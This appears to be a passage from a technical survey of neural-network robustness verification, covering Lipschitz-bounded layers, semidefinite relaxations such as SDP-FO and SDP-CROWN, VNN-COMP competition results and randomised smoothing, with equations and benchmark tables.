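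The correction was needed because the original program computed $q_j/(q_i+10^{-6})$ instead of $q_j/q_i$, to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the entries of $T$ too small, so $T-W^\top W$ may not be positive semidefinite and the layer may expand distances. Hu and colleagues discovered the mistake. Araujo and colleagues then replaced each $q_i$ with its exponential, which is never zero, and trained the networks again. The certified accuracy at radius 1 fell by almost seven percentage points. The paper had claimed better results than all earlier designs at every radius. After the correction, almost-orthogonal layers do better on CIFAR-10 from 72/255 upwards, while SLL still leads at 36/255 and on CIFAR-100.

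Certification takes almost no time, since it only requires the margin. On the validation set of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, certification with the largest SLL network took 8 seconds, compared with 41 minutes on the same four graphics cards for a method that computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image.

### A guarantee over a whole region

Each of these certificates covers a small ball around one image. That is enough to measure certified accuracy on a test set, but it doesn't cover inputs far from every test image. For a vehicle controller, a condition such as "this function never increases" must hold in every state the vehicle can reach. Covering such a region with small balls is impractical, because in 40 dimensions it would take at least $(1/0.15)^{40}\approx10^{33}$ balls of radius 0.15 to cover a ball of radius 1.

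Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, studied this problem on Adversarial Spheres, an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier computes one number $f(x)$, negative for the inner sphere and positive for the outer. Earlier work on this dataset had found that even very accurate classifiers have adversarial examples. Soletskyi and Dalrymple required

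$$\max_{\|x\|_2\le1}f(x)\le0 ,$$

which gives perfect recall on the inner class: the network recognises every point of the inner sphere, whether or not anyone has tested it.

They bound the maximum with Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation of the ReLUs, applied once to the whole ball. Training then only has to find weights together with a dual solution whose value is at most zero. Their version of ADMM first updates the dual variables by solving a linear system. It then restores the semidefinite condition by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix and replacing the negative ones with zero. It repeats these steps until the dual solution is accurate enough, then takes a gradient step on the weights. The bound is still imprecise, so they recompute it with a standard solver after training.

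The networks have two hidden layers, each with three times as many neurons as there are inputs. The last column of the table is for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines fast linear bounds with splitting the problem into cases.

| Input dimensions | Accuracy | Training time | SDP check | α,β-CROWN check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
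| 20 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

All these networks provably classify every point on the inner sphere correctly, so all their errors are on the outer sphere. Because the two classes are equally common, the network with 40 inputs misclassifies about 16% of the points on the outer sphere.

The same method can't guarantee the outer class. The SDP is convex, so a bound that holds on the outer sphere also holds on everything inside it, including the inner sphere. Requiring $f\ge0$ on the outer sphere would therefore force $f\ge0$ on the inner one, where $f$ should be negative.

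Soletskyi and Dalrymple also explain why linear bounds do badly on large regions. For random networks whose widths grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$, they prove that the SDP bound over a ball of fixed radius stays bounded as $d$ grows, while the LP bound for one hidden layer grows at least in proportion to $d$. Their LP proof first replaces the ball with the cube around it. Computing the neurons' ranges from the ball itself would reduce the growth to about $\sqrt d$, which is still worse than the SDP. Cutting the region into small pieces makes linear bounds accurate, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with $d$.

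When they replaced the spheres with the surfaces of two cubes, which corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the method failed in far fewer dimensions. Accuracy fell from 98.6% in two dimensions to 61.7% in five, where always answering "inner" would score 50%. They suspect that the SDP bound, whose error grows with the dimension in this norm, becomes too loose to guide training. The result for 40 dimensions also depends on one class fitting inside a simple convex region that excludes the other, and nobody has a comparable description of all pictures of cats.

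### Does a Lipschitz limit cost accuracy?

The usual objection to these networks is that limiting their steepness everywhere makes them less accurate and less expressive, and the results on CIFAR-10 seem to support it. The Lipschitz-limited networks in the table classify between 72% and 79% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 95% for the standard networks trained by Cisse and colleagues and by Mądry and colleagues, and 87% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. The largest corrected SLL network has almost six times as many parameters as the smallest, but is less than two percentage points more accurate.

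The limit itself can't be the whole reason. Since rescaling the scores can meet any limit without changing an answer, what the limit restricts is the margin that the network can reach, and even this need not cost accuracy. Suppose that any two points from different classes $A$ and $B$ are at least $2r$ apart. The function

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)\big)$$

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because moving a point changes its distance to any set by no more than the distance moved. It is at least $r$ on $A$ and at most $-r$ on $B$, so it classifies every point correctly with a certified radius of $r$. For the two spheres, $\|x\|_2-1.15$ does the same job with a radius of 0.15 at every point. The errors of Soletskyi and Dalrymple's networks on the outer sphere therefore come from the networks, the relaxation or the training, since the safety requirement is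 compatible with perfect accuracy.

This argument also partly answers Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global constants, because a classifier can change gradually between the classes. But the argument shows only that a suitable function exists. A network must also learn that function from a limited number of images and apply it to new ones, which the CIFAR-10 networks do not do well.

Araujo and colleagues' training loss makes the trade-off adjustable by subtracting an offset from the correct class's score, so that the correct class must outscore the others by a larger margin. Doubling the offset from $\sqrt2$ to $2\sqrt2$ lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6% and raised the reported certified accuracy at radius 1 from 16.3% to 29.6%. These numbers date from before the correction, so the radius-1 figures are not valid certificates, but the direction of the effect is clear. On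 MNIST, Pauli and colleagues' results varied with the method and the limit. Compared with ordinary training, the LipSDP penalty lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and the barrier method raised it by 0.4, but ADMM with an enforced limit lowered it by about eight.

Another possible source of loss is that a semidefinite condition rejects some networks whose true Lipschitz constant is small. Suppose 100 ReLUs each receive $x$ plus a bias, and the output adds 50 of them and subtracts the other 50. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the output is constant. If the added neurons switch on at $x=0$ and the subtracted ones at $x=1$, the output rises with slope 50 in between. LipSDP's bound doesn't depend on the biases, so it must be at least 50 for both networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* proves that changing only the biases in a layer of $d$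 neurons can raise the true constant from zero to a value proportional to $d$.

The same paper (2026) proposes changing the activation function and returning to the simple product of norms. Each neuron outputs both $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The derivatives of this pair, $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, always form a vector of length 1, so no neuron can go flat and leave the bound larger than necessary. Trigonometric identities also turn a bias into a change in the next layer's weights, which the product of norms does take into account. According to the paper, these networks reached a lower classification loss than sandwich, almost-orthogonal, convex potential and SLL networks at most of the Lipschitz limits it tested. A lower loss at the same limit suggests better margins but does not guarantee higher certified accuracy.

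## Making semidefinite verification scale, 2020 to 2026

The lifted relaxation of November 2018 certified networks that linear programming could not, but checking one MNIST digit took about 25 minutes on a network with only 350 hidden neurons. The difficulty is the size of the matrix $P$, which has a row for every neuron. $P$ is symmetric, so with 10,000 neurons it has about 50 million distinct entries, which take less than a gigabyte to store. But an interior-point method, the standard kind of solver, also solves a system of linear equations at every step, and in the worst case this system has an unknown for each of those entries. Storing its coefficients would take about 10 petabytes (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*).

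They estimated that running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons. The matrix that took 25 minutes had 1,135 rows, so at this rate a matrix with 10,000 rows would take about 22 years per digit. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes about as many constraints as matrix entries, whereas the ReLU relaxation has only about four per neuron. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that the time for existing semidefinite methods grows roughly with the cube of the size, which would still mean 12 days per digit.

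### SDP-FO: an eigenvalue in place of a matrix

Dathathri and colleagues wanted to certify networks trained without verification in mind. Their method, SDP-FO, works on the dual of the lifted relaxation, whose unknowns are the multipliers on the constraints. A network with 10,000 neurons has only about 40,000 multipliers.

As in the S-procedure, they multiply each constraint by a non-negative multiplier and add the results to the lead of the wrong class. This gives a quadratic function of the list $x$ of all inputs and neuron values,

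$$a(\lambda)+g(\lambda)^\top x+\tfrac12\,x^\top H(\lambda)\,x ,$$

and its maximum is an upper bound on the true lead. To bound the maximum, they compute a range for every neuron in advance and rescale so that each entry of $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Let $v=(1,x)$, and let $M(\lambda)$ be the symmetric matrix for which $v^\top Mv=2g^\top x+x^\top Hx$. Now choose a non-negative number $\kappa_i$ for each entry of $v$. If $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M$ is positive semidefinite, then

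$$\tfrac12\,v^\top Mv\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_iv_i^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i .$$

If the matrix fails the test because its lowest eigenvalue is $-\mu$, adding $\mu$ to every $\kappa_i$ repairs it, as in the first semidefinite certificate. Any non-negative $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ therefore prove that

$$\text{lead of the wrong class}\;\le\;a(\lambda)+\tfrac12\sum_i(\kappa_i+\mu),$$

with $\mu=0$ if no repair is necessary.

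Without the matrix condition, gradient descent can reduce the bound directly, as long as it resets negative multipliers to zero. The Lanczos algorithm computes the one eigenvector the gradient requires, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' training method. It needs only products of the matrix $M$ with vectors, so it never has to store $M$. Each constraint relates a layer to the weighted sums from the layer before it, so multiplying $M$ by a vector means passing the vector forwards and backwards through the network's layers. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

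The search starts from the bound already given by the neurons' ranges. Every step produces another valid bound, so the search can stop as soon as one falls below zero. Lanczos only approximates the lowest eigenvalue, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final certificate with an exact eigenvalue routine. On a large convolutional network, this takes five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos.

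### What SDP-FO certified

The table gives percentages of 500 test images, for perturbations measured per pixel. SDP-NN and PGD-NN are the networks from the 2018 comparison, and only SDP-NN was trained to be verifiable.

| Network | Limit | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, SDP-FO | Certified, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SDP-NN | 0.1 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| MNIST, PGD-NN | 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
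| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 10,000 neurons | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 20,000 neurons | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

In 2018, 9% of the digits tested on PGD-NN had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. SDP-FO leaves only 2.4% undecided, so most of that gap existed because the bound was loose, not because the attack was weak. The improvement comes from computing the neurons' ranges with CROWN, a bound-propagation method, instead of interval arithmetic. It doesn't come from the new solver, whose bounds on matching problems were slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver.

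An interior-point solver would have run out of memory on the convolutional networks. SDP-FO took up to three hours per image on them with one graphics card, and up to 15 minutes on the smaller fully connected networks. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but its bounds get looser as networks get larger. The gap between PGD accuracy and certified accuracy is 13 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 neurons and 31 points on the one with 20,000. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap widened further on even larger networks, and concluded that these would need either a better relaxation or a better way of solving it.

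They also certified a network that generates digits. Its input is a short code for an image, and they wanted to prove that small changes to the code keep the squared distance between the generated image and the original below a threshold. This objective is quadratic, so SDP-FO can handle it directly, while a linear program requires a looser approximation. SDP-FO certified half the digits at perturbations about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

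### Splitting the problem and shrinking the matrix

Another way to tighten a relaxation is to split the attacker's region into parts, bound each part separately and keep the worst result. In the two-neuron network, the semidefinite bound was $2.41\,\varepsilon$ and the true maximum was $2\varepsilon$. If we split the square of permitted inputs along the lines where $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ change sign, neither ReLU can switch within any of the four parts, so the network is linear in each. The worst of the four bounds is then exactly $2\varepsilon$. But $n$ undecided neurons can require up to $2^n$ parts. In 2021, Anderson and colleagues worked out which splits most reduce the worst-case error when there are only a few parts, for both linear and semidefinite relaxations.

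Another approach is to split the matrix, as LayerSDP (Batten et al., 2021) does. It replaces the large semidefinite condition with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers, which is possible because each constraint involves only neighbouring layers. Chordal-LipSDP later used the same structure for Lipschitz bounds. LayerSDP also adds the upper edges of the LP triangles as constraints, so its bounds are at least as tight as those of the original relaxation.

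Low-rank methods keep the matrix whole but store it in compressed form. Every positive semidefinite matrix can be written as $P=VV^\top$, where each row of $V$ is a vector that represents one variable. In the three-variable example, the best solution consists of three vectors in a plane, so $V$ needs only two columns. If ten columns are enough for a network with 10,000 neurons, $V$ has 100,000 entries, while $P$ has 50 million distinct ones. The problem is no longer convex in $V$, so a solver can stop at a suboptimal solution. The value there is below the relaxation's true maximum and isn't a proven bound, so the method still has to find multipliers that pass the matrix test.

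Chiu and Zhang built a verifier of this kind in 2023. On a small fully connected MNIST network, with perturbations of up to 1.0 in the $\ell_2$ norm, it certified 53% of the images. No method could have certified more than 54%, because the PGD attack succeeded on the rest. The best possible LP certified 9%. The low-rank verifier took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for any of the convolutional networks in the comparison.

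### SDP-CROWN and the $\ell_2$ norm

The fastest verifiers use bound propagation. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and work backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with whichever line makes the margin smaller. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin, $g^\top x+h$, where $x$ is the input, and the bound's minimum over the permitted region has a simple formula. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network and runs efficiently on graphics cards. Wong and Kolter's backward pass was an early method of this kind. The later α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent.

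Each pair of lines depends only on the range of a single neuron. This loses relatively little when the attacker has a separate limit for every pixel, because the allowed region is a box. It loses more under an $\ell_2$ limit, where an attacker who changes one pixel a lot has less room to change the others. A method that treats coordinates separately has to enclose the ball of radius $\rho$ in a box whose corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

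To see what this does to a bound, take the function $-\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ with 784 inputs, all starting at zero, and let the attacker move a distance of 1. The true minimum is $-28$, which the attacker reaches by raising every input by 1/28. On the range from −1 to 1, the upper line for each ReLU is $\tfrac12x_i+\tfrac12$, so bound propagation gives

$$-\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)\;\ge\;-\tfrac12\sum_ix_i-392 .$$

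The sum on the right-hand side can subtract at most another $14$, so the bound is $-406$. All of the looseness comes from the constant. A ReLU equals $\tfrac12x_i+\tfrac12|x_i|$, so the constant only has to cover half the sum of the $|x_i|$. That half-sum is 392 at a corner of the box but never more than 14 inside the ball.

Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes $g$ and compute a better constant directly from the ball. They derive it from a semidefinite relaxation, but we can get the same formula with a single multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ on the constraint $\rho^2-\|x-\hat x\|_2^2\ge0$, where $\hat x$ is the original input. For a layer of ReLUs with output weights $c$,

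$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-g^\top x\;\ge\;\sum_i\Big[c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-g_ix_i+\tfrac\lambda2(x_i-\hat x_i)^2\Big]-\tfrac\lambda2\rho^2 .$$

Each bracket contains only one coordinate, so we can minimise it with a formula, and the result is the new constant. In the example, each bracket is at least $-1/(8\lambda)$, and the constant is $-98/\lambda-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=14$ the constant is $-14$, so the bound is exactly $-28$. Any other positive $\lambda$ gives a valid but looser bound.

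SDP-CROWN adds one such multiplier per layer to α-CROWN and tunes it along with the slopes, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation has about $n^2$ unknowns for a layer of $n$ neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes and can be up to $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the old one. For deeper networks or other centres, they have only experimental evidence.

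The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for 200 test images, with the average time per image in brackets. The time for the 2013 product of norms is the total for all images. GCP-CROWN improves on bound propagation by splitting ReLUs into cases and adding further linear constraints.

| Network | $\ell_2$ limit | Upper bound from PGD | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Product of norms | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
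| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 (1 s) | 41 (173 s) | 29 (0.02 s) | 32.5 (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 0 (66 s) | 0 (309 s) | 77 (1 s) | 79.5 (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 (9 s) | 3 (290 s) | 33 (0.3 s) | 49.5 (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 (47 s) | 6 (286 s) | 47.5 (1.2 s) | 63.5 (73 s) |

The CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, and SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy on it is nine percentage points below the upper bound set by the attack. The product of norms comes second on the three convolutional networks and takes almost no computation. It ranks this high partly because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, so the results don't show how SDP-CROWN would do on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The $\ell_2$ limit for ConvLarge is also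 very small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about a seventh of a brightness step.

Chiu and colleagues could run both SDP-CROWN and the low-rank semidefinite verifier only on the fully connected network, where SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images and the low-rank verifier certified 53%. That difference is large, although they describe SDP-CROWN as nearly as tight as full semidefinite methods. SDP-CROWN was about 400 times faster, so it is better to think of it as a much improved form of bound propagation.

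### Deep networks can leave the solver no room

Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that network depth is a more fundamental obstacle to scaling semidefinite verification than the amount of computation, which most attempts assume is the obstacle. An interior-point solver moves through matrices that satisfy all the constraints and have only positive eigenvalues. If no such matrix exists, the solver can become numerically unstable or fail to identify the optimum.

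A single neuron that is off for every permitted input is enough to cause this. If the upper limit on its output is zero, the constraints force its diagonal entry in $P$ to zero, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue. Verifiers remove such neurons beforehand, but finding all of them is about as hard as the original problem. Neurons with very small weights have a similar effect because they keep the smallest eigenvalue close to zero.

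Ueda and colleagues measured how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and 512-bit arithmetic. On MNIST, the average fell from 0.00002 with two layers to 0.0000000035 with eight, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero with ten or more. They also found values at or near zero in benchmark networks with 100 neurons per layer, whatever the training method.

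They then tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images. The table shows how often the solver reached an optimum with the original relaxation and with the two remedies that made a clear difference.

| Layers | Original relaxation | ReLU equation with a tolerance of 0.01 | No limits on hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

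The other three were two ways of rescaling the problem and a relaxation based on a "leaky" ReLU, which lets some negative input through. They solved at most 8% of the ten-layer problems. The tolerance loosened the bounds considerably, but removing the limits on hidden neurons barely changed them. Ueda and colleagues conclude that these limits do more harm than good.

This conflicts with Raghunathan and colleagues' finding that, without the limits, their relaxation left more than 90% of test images uncertified. The newer networks were much narrower, and the comparison of bounds covers only problems that every method solved, which excludes the deepest networks. It is therefore still unclear whether wide networks need the limits. Even at an optimum, the bound may also be too loose to give a certificate.

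The problem makes certificates harder to find, but any multipliers that pass the matrix test still prove their bound. In SDP-FO's version of the dual, sufficiently large $\kappa_i$ always pass the test strictly, which guarantees that the relaxation and its dual have the same optimal value. But the best bound may require infinitely large multipliers, in which case the search can approach it but never reach it. Ueda and colleagues didn't test methods like SDP-FO, but they expect the problem to affect them more than interior-point solvers.

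### Branch and bound in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Since 2020, the annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. The leading tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. If the bound for an image is inconclusive, the tool picks a ReLU that could be on or off and computes a new bound for each case. It drops the cases it has proved safe and splits the rest again. Reluplex and the mixed-integer solvers also worked through cases, but the newer tools' bounds take so little computation that a graphics card can handle large batches of cases at once. A semidefinite bound may be tighter, but in the minutes or hours it takes to compute, a linear method can split the problem many times.

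α,β-CROWN won in both years. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe thirteen in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. None of the descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was close behind. Its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly from known techniques.

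These methods have become much faster on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove a single property for most of them. In 2026, the three highest-ranked tools each solved all 186 tasks on these networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds per task.

Image classifiers are still difficult to verify, even when they are trained to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such convolutional networks, each checked by α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, one network classifies 83.5% of ordinary images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Both figures are much better than those for SDP-FO's networks at the same limit, so a developer who can choose the training method gains more from training for verification than from a tighter relaxation.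 A wider version of the network classifies 85.4% of ordinary images correctly, but its certified accuracy is only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all of these images were safe, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% to 72.6%, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

Whether a verifier's result is correct also depends on its code and arithmetic. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. In the longer term, they aim to require tools to output proofs that others can check. The multipliers of a semidefinite relaxation are already such a proof, since checking them requires only one matrix test.

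### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and answers with the most common label. Suppose the network gives label $y$ to a noisy copy with probability $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation shorter than

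$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can change the most common label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The worst case is a flat boundary that cuts off a share $1-p$ of the noisy copies. Such a boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the image, so the attacker has to move that far before half the copies cross it. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 1.16.

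We don't know $p$ exactly, so we estimate a lower limit from samples. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\,\sigma$. The certificate for a given image also has a chance of up to 0.1% of being wrong, a risk that a deterministic certificate doesn't have.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for architectures that no relaxation can handle. Cohen and colleagues used it on full-size ImageNet photographs and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. But the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network, so the method cannot verify a network as it is, as Dathathri and colleagues point out. Each certified answer also requires thousands of runs, and the network usually needs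 training on noisy images to stay accurate. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about a third of a brightness step.

### The size of certified networks

SDP-FO scaled to networks with about 20,000 neurons and 2 million parameters, and SDP-CROWN to networks with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Branch and bound has scaled to somewhat larger networks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 127 of 200 tasks, which were split evenly between two CIFAR-100 networks. At least 27 of the proofs are therefore for the larger network, which has 3.8 million parameters.

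The number of parameters can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some networks in the competition have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of its tasks only one pixel may change. Networks designed to be certifiable can also be much larger, because their certificates require only the margin. Araujo and colleagues' largest SLL network has 236 million parameters and gives a deterministic certificate for every image it classifies, though the certified radius is often small.

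All of these networks are small compared with current language models. Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as the SLL network and 400,000 times as many as the largest network that SDP-CROWN certified.
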